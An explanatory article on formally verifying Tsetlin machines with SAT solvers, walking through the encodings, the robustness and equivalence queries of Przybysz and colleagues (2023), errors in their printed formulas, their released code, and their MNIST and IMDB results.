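# Formal verification of Tsetlin machines: the work of Ole-Christoffer Granmo and colleagues

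## What a Tsetlin machine computes and what it means to verify one

A Tsetlin machine is a classifier that learns short logical patterns over yes/no inputs and decides by counting the patterns that match. Formally verifying one means proving that its decisions have a stated property, for instance that no change to three pixels of a given picture will alter the label. Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines*, were the first to check the robustness of Tsetlin machines with an automated logic solver. They translated trained machines into propositional logic, which uses AND, OR and NOT, and used the solver to check whether small input changes alter a decision and whether two machines agree.

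Emilia Przybysz, Bimal Bhattarai, Cosimo Persia, Ana Ozaki, Ole-Christoffer Granmo and Jivitesh Sharma wrote the paper. Przybysz, Persia and Ozaki were at the University of Bergen and the other three at the University of Agder, both in Norway. Przybysz and colleagues posted a first version online on 25 March 2023 and a revised twelve-page version on 2 July, after the International Symposium on the Tsetlin Machine had accepted the paper. The symposium met in Newcastle upon Tyne on 29 and 30 August. The published version is on pages 13 to 20 of the proceedings, IEEE's *2023 International Symposium on the Tsetlin Machine (ISTM 2023)*.

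Granmo, who heads the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research at the University of Agder, invented the Tsetlin machine and introduced it in 2018. The Norwegian research consortium NORA gave him a prize for that work in 2022, according to the university's *Ole-Christoffer Granmo is AI researcher of the decade*.

### The vote

A Tsetlin machine takes a row of d bits as input. For a film review, each bit can record whether a certain word occurs. The machine has n monomials, each an AND of literals. A literal is an input bit or its negation. (Most papers on Tsetlin machines call a monomial a "clause", a word that has a different meaning in work on solvers.) Half of the monomials vote for the class and half against it, but a monomial votes only when all of its literals are true of the input.

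Przybysz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy machine of four monomials and the comment "How truly, friendly, charming, and cordial is this unpretentious old serial".

| What the monomial requires | Its vote | On this comment |
|---|---|---|
| "truly" present; "depressive", "long" and "worst" absent | positive | matches |
| "boring", "worst", "long" and "pretentious" absent | positive | matches |
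| "excellent", "good" and "like" absent | negative | matches |
| "friendly", "charming" and "fascinating" absent | negative | does not match |

P is the number of matching positive monomials and Q is the number of matching negative ones. The comment has P = 2 and Q = 1, so the machine classifies it as positive. Anyone can see why by reading the monomials, and can also see some odd behaviour. Three of the four monomials only require words to be absent, so the machine classifies a comment containing none of the twelve words as negative, by two votes to one.

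In *The Tsetlin Machine*, Granmo (2018) first describes a basic version that takes the OR of its monomials, so a single match is enough for a positive answer. He then replaces the OR with a sum of votes, because real data are noisy and the sum tolerates a few bad monomials. Problems with more than two classes, such as recognizing the ten digits, use one machine per class and choose the class with the largest P − Q.

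The two papers treat ties differently. Granmo assigns a tie to the positive side, whereas the definition in Przybysz and colleagues requires P to exceed Q. This difference hardly matters in everyday use, but it matters in verification because a proof concerns exact decisions, and one vote can determine whether an input is robust or fragile.

### How the machine learns its monomials

Learning means choosing the literals for each monomial. There are 2d candidates, since every input bit can enter plain or negated, and each candidate has its own Tsetlin automaton, a device that M. L. Tsetlin developed in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The automaton is an integer from 1 to 2N, and the literal is included in the monomial only when the integer is above N. A reward moves the integer away from the middle of the range, which makes the current choice harder to reverse. A penalty moves it towards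 the middle and eventually across, which reverses the choice. Granmo (2022), in *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines*, presents the same integer as a graded memory that runs from 1, "Maximally Forgotten", to 10, "Maximally Memorized".

Training examples arrive one at a time, and the automata receive one of two kinds of feedback. Type I feedback goes to the positive monomials if the example is positive and to the negative ones if it is negative. If the monomial matches the example, each literal that is true of the example moves towards inclusion with probability (s − 1)/s, and each false literal moves towards exclusion with probability 1/s. If the monomial does not match, every literal moves towards exclusion with probability 1/s. Over many examples, the monomial comes to contain a combination of literals that often occurs together.

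Type I feedback builds monomials that capture frequent patterns, while Type II feedback removes false matches. Type II feedback goes to monomials that vote for the wrong output, and it changes only those that match the example. In these monomials, every literal that is false for the example moves one step towards inclusion. Once one of these literals is included, the monomial no longer matches that example.

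The setting s in these probabilities is called specificity. At s = 10, a true literal in a matching monomial moves towards inclusion nine times in ten, while the steps that push literals out happen one time in ten. At s = 2, each happens half the time. A high s therefore favours long monomials that match few inputs, and a low s favours short ones that match many. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to graph inputs, still describes the standard machine and the role of s in this way.

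In their appendix, Przybysz and colleagues trace a few training steps of a tiny machine with one positive and one negative monomial. Its inputs record whether a review contains each of the words "great", "boring", "bad", "interesting" and "truly". Both monomials start empty, with every automaton one step from including its literal, and an empty monomial counts as matching. The first review, "This movie was truly great and interesting", has a positive label. Type I feedback most likely fills the positive monomial with the five literals that are true of this review, which require "great", "interesting" and "truly" to be present and "boring" and "bad" to be absent. The negative monomial has matched wrongly, so Type II feedback fills it with the five opposite literals. The next review, "Truly boring and bad movie", has a negative label. The negative monomial doesn't match it, because it requires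 "truly" to be absent. Type I feedback then happens to remove that requirement, and from then on the monomial matches the review.

A further setting, the margin T, rations the feedback. For a positive example, each monomial gets feedback with probability (T − v)/2T, where v is P − Q, capped at T above and at −T below. With T = 25 the probability is one half when the vote is tied and zero once the positive side leads by 25, so monomials that the machine does not need for one pattern remain free to learn another. (The algorithm printed in the 2023 paper has v as Q − P. That would make feedback strongest where the machine is already right, and must be a slip; Granmo has it the right way round.)

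This randomness affects only training. When training stops, the automata no longer change state, so the list of monomials is fixed and the same input bits always produce the same P and Q. Verification applies to this fixed list. A second training run on the same data may well produce different monomials, and a proof about the first machine does not carry over to the second.

The logical translation must treat empty monomials the same way the trained machine does. Granmo deletes them at the end of training. If a programmer instead kept one and counted it as matching, it would add the same vote on every input, and the translation would have to include that vote.

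### Testing and verification

Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples not used in training. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits on which Przybysz and colleagues trained some of their machines, has 10,000 test images. A machine's accuracy on them is a good estimate of its accuracy on more images of the same kind. But there are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, since each has 784 bits. Even if a machine classifies one image correctly, it may misclassify another that is nearly identical.

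Verification replaces the sample with a region and covers all of it. The usual region is everything within ε bit flips of a given input. Its size grows quickly:

- With one flip there are 784 altered images.
- There are about 80 million ways to choose exactly three pixels to flip.
- There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose exactly five.

A program that classifies a million images per second would need about four weeks to try every choice of five pixels in a single image.

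In the toy film-review machine, the region is small enough to check by hand. Only twelve words affect the vote, so there are twelve possible single flips of the comment about the old serial. Adding "long" or "worst" disables both positive monomials and changes the vote from 2–1 to 0–1. Removing "truly", or adding "depressive", "boring" or "pretentious", disables one positive monomial and produces a 1–1 tie. The other six flips leave the comment positive. Six of the twelve flips therefore overturn the decision under the 2023 paper's tie rule, but only two do under Granmo's original rule.

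For larger machines, a SAT (satisfiability) solver does the check. This program either finds values that make a propositional formula true or proves that none exist. The user writes a formula that describes a counterexample, which is an input within ε flips of the given one that the machine classifies differently. If the solver finds values for the variables, they give the altered input, and anyone can confirm it by running the machine. If the solver proves that no values exist, there is no such input. The solver can rule out many inputs in one step instead of checking each one. In the toy machine, for example, once it has set "long" to present, it can rule out both positive monomials whatever the other words are.

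Most SAT solvers take formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of ORs of literals. In SAT solving, each OR is called a "clause", whereas a monomial is an AND of literals.

Przybysz and colleagues point out that the solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the model in the worst case, so a solver may run out of time before finding a counterexample or a proof. A timeout leaves the question open, so it is neither a pass nor a failure. The same limit applies to binarized neural networks (BNNs), whose weights and neuron outputs take only two values. Nina Narodytska and colleagues had earlier applied the same general method to these networks.

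### Robustness, equivalence and similarity

A machine is ε-robust at an input if no change of at most ε bits alters its decision there. No machine that gives both answers can be 1-robust at every input, because flipping one bit at a time can turn a positive input into a negative one, and the answer must change at some step. It therefore makes sense to measure how many realistic inputs lie at a safe distance from such a step. For this purpose, Przybysz and colleagues also define robustness for a set of inputs, which requires the property to hold at a stated share of them.

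Two machines are equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input, even if their monomials differ. For example, inconsistent training data can leave a machine with a monomial that contains both a literal and its negation. That monomial never matches any input, so deleting it gives an equivalent machine. Two machines with the same accuracy on a test set are not necessarily equivalent, because they can make errors on different examples or disagree only on inputs outside the test set.

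Full agreement is a strong requirement for two separately trained models, so Przybysz and colleagues introduce a weaker one. Two machines are ε-similar at an input if they agree on it and on every input within ε bit flips of it. Neither machine has to be robust, since both may change their decision at the same flip and still agree. If both machines are ε-robust at an input and agree on it, they must also be ε-similar there. Equivalence is the case ε = d, since d flips are enough to reach every input.

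All three properties concern the bits that the machine receives rather than the original picture or text. Przybysz and colleagues convert grey-scale digits to black and white with a threshold that adapts to the surrounding pixels. A faint change of shade across the original image might flip no bits or many, and a proof that covers three flips applies only if the change flips no more than three bits.

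A proof of robustness also does not show that the machine's decision is correct, because the definition compares the machine's answers with each other and does not use the true label. In the third training review of the appendix's five-word example, the writer expected the movie to be "bad and boring" but found it "truly good", and the label is positive. Since "good" is not among the five words, this review produces the same bits as "Truly boring and bad movie", whose label is negative. Any machine that works from those five words must give both reviews the same answer, and will be wrong about one of them even if a solver proves that the answer is robust.

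## How a trained machine and its properties are written in logic

A SAT solver works with Boolean variables and the rules that connect them, so a trained Tsetlin machine must be written in that form before a solver can check it. Przybysz and colleagues describe the machine with one variable for each monomial, a set of variables that count the votes on each side, and an output variable o. The solver can choose values for the input bits, and the rules then determine the values of all these other variables.

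The formulas use ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR and ¬ for NOT. A → B means that B is true whenever A is, and A ↔ B means that A and B are both true or both false.

### Monomials, counters and the output

Each monomial gets a variable v that is true exactly when the monomial matches. For a monomial that requires the first bit to be 1 and the second to be 0, the rule is v ↔ (x1 ∧ ¬x2). In CNF this becomes three clauses: (¬v ∨ x1), (¬v ∨ ¬x2) and (v ∨ ¬x1 ∨ x2). A monomial with k literals takes k + 1 clauses.

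Propositional logic has no numbers, so counting the votes takes more work. A sequential counter does it by keeping a running count. Let l(1), l(2) and so on be the variables to count, and let r(i,j) stand for "at least j of the first i are true". The rules are:

- r(1,1) ↔ l(1), and r(1,j) is false for every j above 1.
- r(i,1) ↔ l(i) ∨ r(i−1,1), for i above 1.
- r(i,j) ↔ (l(i) ∧ r(i−1,j−1)) ∨ r(i−1,j), for i and j above 1.

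By the last rule, at least j of the first i variables are true if at least j were already true before the i-th, or if at least j − 1 were and the i-th is also true. The final row of the counter holds the total. If three of five variables are true, that row is true, true, true, false, false.

Carsten Sinz introduced the counter in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints* (2005) to express "at most k of these variables are true". The traditional method is to write one clause for every group of k + 1 variables, forbidding them all to be true together. For at most three flips among 784 pixels, that takes about 15.6 billion clauses, while Sinz's counter needs 5,478 clauses and 2,349 extra variables. When the limit is a single flip among d bits, his encoding has 3d − 4 clauses. *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, by Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux,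 has since reduced this to little more than 2d.

Sinz's rules work in only one direction. A true l forces the matching r to be true, but an r may also be true when the l's don't require it. This is harmless when enforcing an upper limit, because a count that is too high only makes the limit harder to meet. Przybysz and colleagues compare two counts, so they need the two-way rules above. With one-way rules, the solver could set the positive count too high and make a negative input look positive. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, use the same two-way counter for the neurons of a BNN.

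Each side of a Tsetlin machine has m = n/2 monomials and its own counter, with variables r⁺ for the positive votes and r⁻ for the negative ones. For each j from 1 to m, a variable o(j) compares the two final rows:

o(j) ↔ (r⁻(m,j) → r⁺(m,j))

The output variable o is true exactly when all the o(j) are true. In other words, whenever there are at least j negative votes, there are also at least j positive ones, which means P ≥ Q.

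Most of the resulting formula consists of counters. A machine with 1,000 monomials has 500 on each side, and each counter has 250,000 variables and about a million clauses. If the monomials average 100 literals, defining them adds only about 101,000 clauses. Doubling the number of monomials roughly quadruples the size of the counters, which is probably one reason the solver slows down so much on larger machines.

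### A two-bit machine, worked through

Przybysz and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a machine that has two input bits. Its positive monomials are x1x2 and ¬x1¬x2, and its negative monomials are x1¬x2 and ¬x1x2, so it gives a positive answer when the two bits are equal. The table shows the values the rules force for the input (0,0) and for (1,0), which has the first bit flipped.

| | Input (0,0) | Input (1,0) |
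|---|---|---|
| Positive monomial x1x2 | false | false |
| Positive monomial ¬x1¬x2 | true | false |
| Negative monomial x1¬x2 | false | true |
| Negative monomial ¬x1x2 | false | false |
| r⁺(2,1), r⁺(2,2) | true, false | false, false |
| r⁻(2,1), r⁻(2,2) | false, false | true, false |
| o(1), o(2) | true, true | false, true |
| o | true | false |

The machine classifies (0,0) as positive and (1,0) as negative, so it is not 1-robust at (0,0). It is not 1-robust at any other input either, because flipping one bit always changes whether the two bits are equal. The paper's Example 4 mistakenly labels (0,0) as negative, even though one positive monomial matches that input and no negative monomial does.

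### The queries

Przybysz and colleagues build the formula for a robustness counterexample from four parts:

- **Flips.** Each input bit has a variable l(j) that is true if the bit is flipped.
- **Limit.** At most ε of the flip variables are true.
- **Altered input.** Where the original bit is 0, x(j) ↔ l(j). Where it is 1, x(j) ↔ ¬l(j).
- **Opposite output.** The machine's encoding holds for the altered input, and o has the opposite value to the machine's answer on the original.

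If the formula is unsatisfiable, the machine is ε-robust at that input. Otherwise, the flip variables set to true show which bits to change. For the two-bit machine at (0,0) with ε = 1, the solver could return l(1) true and l(2) false, which is the flip in the table.

Narodytska and colleagues build their query for BNNs in much the same way, but define robustness differently. Their formula requires an output that differs from the true label, so a network that already misclassifies an image is not robust on that image. Their ε also limits the change in each pixel's value rather than the number of pixels changed.

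The similarity query uses the same flips, limit and altered input. It gives the altered input to two machines and requires their outputs o1 and o2 to differ, so "unsatisfiable" means that the machines are ε-similar at the original input. A correct equivalence query needs no original input or limit on flips. It requires only that the two machines receive the same bits and give different outputs.

In four places, the paper's printed formulas do not express these properties. The corrections below are not in the paper, but each follows from the paper's definitions in a few lines.

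### Ties

The paper defines an input as positive only if P > Q, but o is also true when P = Q. This conflict appears even in a machine with one positive monomial, x1, and one negative monomial, x2.

| Input | P | Q | Answer by the definition | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | negative | true |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | positive | true |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | negative | false |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | negative | true |

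The paper's Theorem 1, which is meant to show that the encoding is correct, states that the encoding can hold with o true exactly when the machine classifies the input as positive. This fails at (1,1) and (0,0), where o is true but the definition gives a negative answer. The error is in the first step of the proof, which takes a positive answer to mean at least as many negative votes as positive ones.

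Because of this mismatch, the solver can report a false counterexample or miss a real one. At (0,1) the answer is negative, and either single flip produces a tie, which is also negative, so the machine is 1-robust by the definition. But o is true at a tie, so the solver would report a false counterexample. At (1,0) the answer is positive, and either flip makes it negative by the definition. The solver would find no input with o false within one flip and would wrongly report that the machine is robust.

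A strict comparison fixes the encoding. The new o is true exactly when r⁺(m,j) ∧ ¬r⁻(m,j) holds for at least one j. This means the positive side reaches some number of votes that the negative side does not, which is equivalent to P > Q. At (1,1), both final rows are "true", so the new o is correctly false. Alternatively, one can keep the printed o and adopt Granmo's original rule, under which a tie is positive. Either fix works if the labels follow the same rule. The problem does not arise in the paper's two-bit example, because exactly one monomial matches each input and ties never occur.

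### The limit on flips

The counter's formula, as printed, contains only the rules for the running count. It doesn't require the count to reach any particular number, and it shouldn't, because the machine's encoding uses the same formula to count votes. But to limit the number of flips, Przybysz and colleagues take the counter for "at least ε + 1 flips" and negate the whole formula. The formula joins its rules with AND, so its negation is true whenever any one rule is false. The solver can therefore satisfy the negation by breaking a single rule, which leaves the number of flips unlimited.

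The failure occurs even at ε = 0, where no flips are allowed and every machine is robust by definition. For the two-bit machine at (0,0), the solver can set l(1) to true and r(1,1) to false, which breaks the rule r(1,1) ↔ l(1) and so satisfies the negated formula. The flip changes the input to (1,0), the answer becomes negative, and the solver reports a counterexample.

Sinz's definition of an encoding helps explain the mistake. An assignment must meet the limit exactly when some setting of the extra variables satisfies the encoding. Negating the encoding gives a formula that is satisfiable if some setting of the extra variables violates the original encoding, which is a much weaker condition than exceeding or meeting a limit.

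The fix is to keep all the counter's rules and add ¬r(d,ε+1), which negates only the counter's output. The rules force r(d,ε+1) to be true whenever more than ε bits flip, so an assignment that flips more than ε bits cannot satisfy the query. The similarity formula has the same error and needs the same fix.

Given enough time, a solver using the printed formula would find a "counterexample" at every input of any machine that can give both outputs, so it could never prove such a machine robust. Since Przybysz and colleagues report many robust images and reviews, they almost certainly ran a different formula from the one they printed.

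### Robustness over a set of inputs

Przybysz and colleagues also check whether a machine is robust on at least a share η of a set of inputs. They give each input a variable c that is true exactly when its robustness query is false, and they count the true variables. By their Theorem 3, the machine has this property exactly when the combined formula is satisfiable.

But the solver can choose to make no flips. The altered input is then the same as the original, so the output does not change, the query is false and c is true. Since this works for every input, the formula is satisfiable whether or not the machine is robust. One suitable choice of flips is enough to satisfy the formula, even though robustness has to hold for all permitted flips. The version for similarity over a set fails in the same way.

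Narodytska and colleagues use a formula of nearly the same form, and it works because it expresses a different property. They look for a single perturbation that, when added to all the images, causes misclassification on at least a given share of them. One such perturbation is a counterexample, so in their case a satisfiable formula means that the network is *not* robust. Przybysz and colleagues allow a separate set of flips for each input and count the inputs that pass. The mistake may have come from adapting the earlier formula to this definition.

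The simplest fix is to run the corrected robustness query once for each input and count the proofs outside the solver. Inputs on which the solver times out then count as undecided. Suppose the required share is 90 of 100 inputs, and the solver proves robustness for 85, finds counterexamples for five and times out on ten. The machine could be robust on anything from 85 to 95 inputs, so the result is undecided. With twelve counterexamples, it could be robust on at most 88 and would fail whatever happened on the other inputs. The threshold should also be rounded up. The paper rounds it down, so for 25 inputs and a share of 0.9 it would accept 22, although the definition requires at least 22.5.

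### Equivalence

Write E1 and E2 for the encodings of two machines that share the same input variables. According to the paper's Theorem 4, the machines are equivalent exactly when

(E1 ∧ o1) ↔ (E2 ∧ o2)

holds for every setting of the variables. This includes settings that break the rules of one encoding. Take two copies of the two-bit machine and give both the input (0,0). Set all the variables of the first copy correctly, so that E1 and o1 are true, and set one counter variable of the second copy incorrectly, so that E2 is false. The left side is now true and the right side false. By this test the machine is not equivalent to itself.

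The correct query is E1 ∧ E2 ∧ (o1 ↔ ¬o2), and the machines are equivalent exactly when it is unsatisfiable. Because both sets of rules must hold, the solver can satisfy the query only by finding an input on which the outputs differ. Narodytska and colleagues use a query of this form for BNNs. The tie rule also affects this query. If one machine ties on an input and the other has a positive majority, they disagree under the paper's definition, but the printed o is true for both, so the query misses the disagreement.

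Przybysz and colleagues applied their equivalence test to one pair of machines, trained on film reviews, and found that the machines were not equivalent. The two machines gave different labels to one of 100 test reviews, which is enough to prove they are not equivalent without relying on Theorem 4.

### The released code

These faults are in the printed formulas, and whether they affect the paper's findings depends on the code that produced the results. The paper links to scripts in bimalb58's GitHub repository *Logical-Tsetlin-Machine-Robustness*, and these scripts avoid most of the faults.

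The formulas come from *robustness_utils_new.py*. Its robustness function keeps all the counter's rules and adds one clause that makes the counter's output false, which correctly limits the number of flips. Its similarity function includes both encodings and requires o1 and o2 to differ. The file has no function for equivalence. A user could check equivalence by calling the similarity function with the limit set to d, but for 5,000 input bits the flip counter alone would have about 25 million variables, so leaving it out would be better.

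The script for the digit images, *Robustness_check.py*, labels a score of zero or more as positive. This matches the printed o, so the script consistently uses Granmo's tie rule instead of the paper's. It also calls the solver separately for each image and never builds the faulty formula for a whole set. If these scripts produced the published tables, the four faults did not affect the robustness results for digits. The tie rule used for the film-review results is less certain, because the repository's instructions don't list a separate robustness script for them.

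The code makes two assumptions of its own. It gives every monomial one vote, and the lines that would repeat a monomial according to its weight are commented out. This is right for the machine the paper describes but would be wrong for one trained with weighted votes. The code also treats an empty monomial as always matching, which is wrong if the trained machine ignores empty monomials.

A bigger limitation is that *Robustness_check.py* doesn't test whether the predicted digit stays the same. It tests each digit's machine separately and counts an image as robust only if all ten keep their yes-or-no outputs, but the label depends on which machine has the largest P − Q. Suppose P − Q is six for the machine for 4 and five for the machine for 9. A flip that lowers only the first value, to four, changes the label from 4 to 9, although both machines still output "yes". Conversely, a machine with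 a low score may change its output without affecting the label.

Narodytska and colleagues add variables to their BNN encoding that compare the scores of every pair of classes. The same could be done for Tsetlin machines with the counters already described. Class a scores higher than class b when P(a) − Q(a) > P(b) − Q(b), or equivalently when P(a) + Q(b) > P(b) + Q(a). Each side of the second inequality is a count of matching monomials, so two sequential counters and a strict comparison are enough for each pair.

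## What the experiments on images and film reviews found

Przybysz and colleagues tested their method on the MNIST digits and on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained each machine for 400 iterations, then used the Glucose SAT solver to check whether flipping at most one, three or five input bits could change the machine's output. Each check had a 300-second limit on an eight-core desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. They also tried a solver that Kai Jia and Martin Rinard had built for BNNs, but it ran out of memory. The results date from 2023.

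### Digits

The three machines for digit recognition had 500, 1,000 and 2,000 monomials per digit, with test accuracies of 97.41%, 98.22% and 98.25%. Przybysz and colleagues checked each machine on 200 test images, 20 per digit. The table separates the images with counterexamples from those on which the solver ran out of time.

| ε | Monomials | Solved | Robust | Counterexample | Timed out | Mean time when solved |
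|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 171 | 29 | 0 | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 184 | 16 | 0 | 2.81 s |
| 1 | 2,000 | 200 | 184 | 16 | 0 | 13.85 s |
| 3 | 500 | 162 | 45 | 117 | 38 | 26.11 s |
| 3 | 1,000 | 57 | 29 | 28 | 143 | 105.85 s |
| 3 | 2,000 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 193 | 258.36 s |
| 5 | 500 | 124 | 0 | 124 | 76 | 70.61 s |
| 5 | 1,000 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 188 | 268.54 s |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | – |

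At ε = 1, the two larger machines were robust on 92% of the images and the smallest on 85.5%. Przybysz and colleagues conclude that machines with more monomials resist perturbation better. They may be right, but they trained only one machine of each size, and the difference of 13 images out of 200 could partly be due to chance in training or in the choice of images.

The results for three flips don't show how robustness changes with size, because so many images timed out. The solver proved the smallest machine robust on 45 images and left 38 undecided, so the machine is robust on between 22.5% and 41.5% of the images. For the middle machine the range is 14.5% to 86%. The robust share of the solved images rises with size, from 28% to 51% to 71%, but this is not reliable evidence of improvement. The last figure is based on only the seven images that the solver finished, which may not be typical.

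Results at a smaller ε can narrow some of these ranges, because a single flip that changes the answer is also a counterexample at ε = 3. The largest machine had 16 images with such a flip at ε = 1, but the solver found only two counterexamples at ε = 3. If both tests used the same images, this machine is 3-robust on at most 92% of them, although the row for ε = 3 alone would allow 99%.

An alternative to the solver is to try every combination of flips. This takes almost no time for one flip, and a program that classifies a million images per second would get through all combinations of up to three flips in about 80 seconds per image. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would need less than a quarter of an hour per image and would leave no image undecided. This approach becomes impractical only at five flips. With five flips, the solver found counterexamples for 124 images on the smallest machine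 in 71 seconds on average, but it never proved that a digit image was robust.

### What "robust" means for ten digits

Przybysz and colleagues state that they ran the digit experiment on each class's machine separately, as the released code does, so the table does not directly show whether the predicted digit, which depends on the highest score, can change. For some images, the separate checks are enough to show that it can't. If only the machine for 4 outputs "yes" on the original image, its score is the highest, and if no permitted flip changes any of the ten outputs, its score stays the highest and the label remains 4. When several machines output "yes", or none does, unchanged outputs don't guarantee an unchanged label. Images with a single "yes" are probably common, since training raises each machine's vote on its own digit and lowers it on the others, but Przybysz and colleagues don't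 report how many of the 200 there were. Some counterexamples may also leave the label unchanged, so the counts in the table could be too high or too low as measures of how often the predicted digit is safe.

The released script also seems to differ slightly from the version that produced the table. *Robustness_check.py* draws 200 images at random from the whole test file, with repeats possible, instead of 20 per digit. It stops at the first digit machine that fails, adds up the solver times so far and divides by ten. With a limit of 300 seconds per query, an average of 268.54 seconds would mean that the script usually got through at least eight machines before it found a counterexample. That is hard to believe for the middle machine at ε = 5, where no image was robust, so the published times were probably calculated another way.

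### Film reviews

For the reviews, each input bit records whether one of the 5,000 most frequent words occurs, so flipping a bit adds or removes a word. Przybysz and colleagues compared two machines of 1,000 monomials, one trained with the specificity setting s at 20 and the other at 2. They chose these values because earlier work, which did not use a solver, had linked s to robustness. They used 100 test reviews that both machines classified correctly.

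| | s = 20 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 76.65% | 82.53% |
| Average literals per monomial | 225 | 173 |
| ε = 1: robust / solved | 36 / 98 | 56 / 100 |
| ε = 3: robust / solved | 0 / 54 | 17 / 83 |
| ε = 5: robust / solved | 0 / 49 | 8 / 83 |

At ε = 1, the machine with s = 2 is clearly more robust on these reviews. The solver settled all 100 of its queries and found it robust on 56 reviews. The other machine would reach only 38 even if it were robust on both reviews where the solver timed out. Adding or removing a single word can still overturn the s = 2 machine's correct answer on the remaining 44 reviews.

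The comparison is less clear for larger changes. With s = 20, the solver found counterexamples on 62 reviews at ε = 1 but on only 54 at ε = 3. Any counterexample at ε = 1 is also valid at ε = 3, so this machine is robust on at most 38 reviews at ε = 3. The solver proved none of its reviews robust at ε = 3, so the true number is between 0 and 38. For the machine with s = 2, it is between 17 and 34, so either machine could be the more robust one at three flips.

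Shorter monomials may explain the result at ε = 1, because a changed word affects only the monomials that contain it. The average word appears in about 45 monomials of the first machine and 35 of the second. Przybysz and colleagues also point to "negated reasoning", meaning monomials that require words to be absent, which a low s encourages. But the second machine is also more accurate, and they report robustness for only one machine at each setting, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

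The reviews also provide the best evidence that the solver is useful. There are about 26 quadrillion ways to choose five words out of 5,000 (Przybysz and colleagues put the number at "more than 120 billion", which is far too low). Trying them all for one review, at a million per second, would take more than 800 years. The solver proved eight reviews robust against all these changes, within 300 seconds each.

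### Two machines with the same accuracy

Przybysz and colleagues trained a third review machine with the same settings as the second, including s = 2. Both reached a test accuracy of 82.53%, but the equivalence test showed they were not equivalent. The similarity test used another 100 reviews and compared the second machine with each of the other two.

| | s = 20 and s = 2 | Both s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
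| Agree on the unaltered review | 93 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| ε = 1: similar / solved | 43 / 93 | 70 / 74 |
| ε = 3: similar / solved | 41 / 59 | 40 / 60 |

The two machines with the same settings are 1-similar on 70 of the 74 solved reviews. The other 26 reviews were unsolved, so the total for all 100 is between 70 and 96. For the pair with different settings, the total is at most 50. Przybysz and colleagues write that the pair with the same settings remained similar on more reviews than the other pair as ε increased, but at ε = 3 the count is 40 for the pair with the same settings and 41 for the other.

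The similarity counts at ε = 3 are surprisingly high. In the robustness test, the solver did not prove the s = 20 machine 3-robust on any review, but in the similarity test it reported that this machine and an s = 2 machine were 3-similar on 41 reviews. If neither machine is robust on a review, they can be similar there only if they change their answers on exactly the same altered versions. That seems unlikely for two machines that disagree on seven of 100 unaltered reviews. The similarity query should also usually be harder to solve because it contains two machines instead of one. The two tests used different samples, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

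One possible cause is how the code handles timeouts. In *robustness_utils_new.py*, the robustness function labels any query that takes more than 300 seconds "not robust". The similarity function has no such rule. If a timer stops the solver after 600 seconds, the function records the missing answer as "similar". The published table lists fewer solved reviews than tested ones, so Przybysz and colleagues presumably removed the timeouts before counting, but they give no solving times for this test, so readers cannot check. Until someone reruns the test, the similarity counts at ε = 1 and ε = 3 deserve less trust than the agreement on unaltered reviews, which can be computed without a solver.

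### The comparison with binarized neural networks

Przybysz and colleagues also compared a Tsetlin machine with the BNN that Narodytska and colleagues had verified in 2018. The test images came from a harder version of the MNIST digits in which patches of black-and-white pictures fill the background. The BNN code was not available, so they took the BNN's results from the 2018 paper and ran only the Tsetlin machine, which had 1,000 monomials. Both studies used 200 images, the Glucose solver and a time limit of 300 seconds.

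At ε = 1 the two models' results look almost identical. The Tsetlin machine was robust on 145 of 200 solved images, or 72.5%, and the BNN on 138 of 191, or 72.25%. At ε = 5 the BNN study reports 104 solved queries and the Tsetlin study only 34. Przybysz and colleagues conclude that the two models are about equally robust, based on the share of solved queries in which each was robust.

That conclusion does not follow, because the two studies measure ε differently. At ε = 1, one black-or-white pixel may change in the Tsetlin machine's input, while every pixel in the BNN's input may change by one grey level. The BNN's first layers convert grey levels to bits, so such a change flips only the pixels close to the threshold, but it may flip several at once. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, and the near match at 72% appears to be a coincidence.

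The images and the checks differed as well. Narodytska and colleagues used only images that their BNN, which had an accuracy of 70%, classified correctly, and they checked whether the ten-class label could become wrong. Przybysz and colleagues describe a random choice of images and don't mention leaving out the misclassified ones. Their machine's accuracy was 81.56%, so it would have misclassified about 37 of 200 random images before any change to them, and a wrong answer can still count as robust.

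The gap in solved queries at ε = 5 is hard to interpret for the same reasons, and because the two studies used different hardware. Narodytska and colleagues also searched the half of the pixels that mattered most to the network before trying the whole image, which can make finding counterexamples faster. On ordinary MNIST, their plain SAT method solved 180, 187 and 191 of 200 queries as ε rose from 1 to 5, while the number solved for the Tsetlin machine with 1,000 monomials fell from 200 to 12. A larger ε gives the solver more counterexamples to find but also more changes to rule out, and the balance between these effects evidently differed between the two experiments.

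A second method in the 2018 paper, which splits the network into parts and searches them in turn, did better on the images with backgrounds, solving 116 queries at ε = 5. BNN verification has since become faster. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) reports a ninefold speed-up over earlier methods that also produce checkable proofs.

Przybysz and colleagues also compared a Tsetlin machine with a BNN on digits with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. When three quarters of the test images were corrupted, the Tsetlin machine classified 81.2% correctly and the BNN 77.2%. This test measured only accuracy and did not use a solver. The Tsetlin machine had 8,000 monomials, many more than the verified ones, so each of its vote counters would need 16 million variables in the logical encoding. The counters of the 2,000-monomial machine need one million each, and the solver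 had already failed on all 200 of that machine's queries at ε = 5.

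## Whether logic-based learners are easier to verify than neural networks

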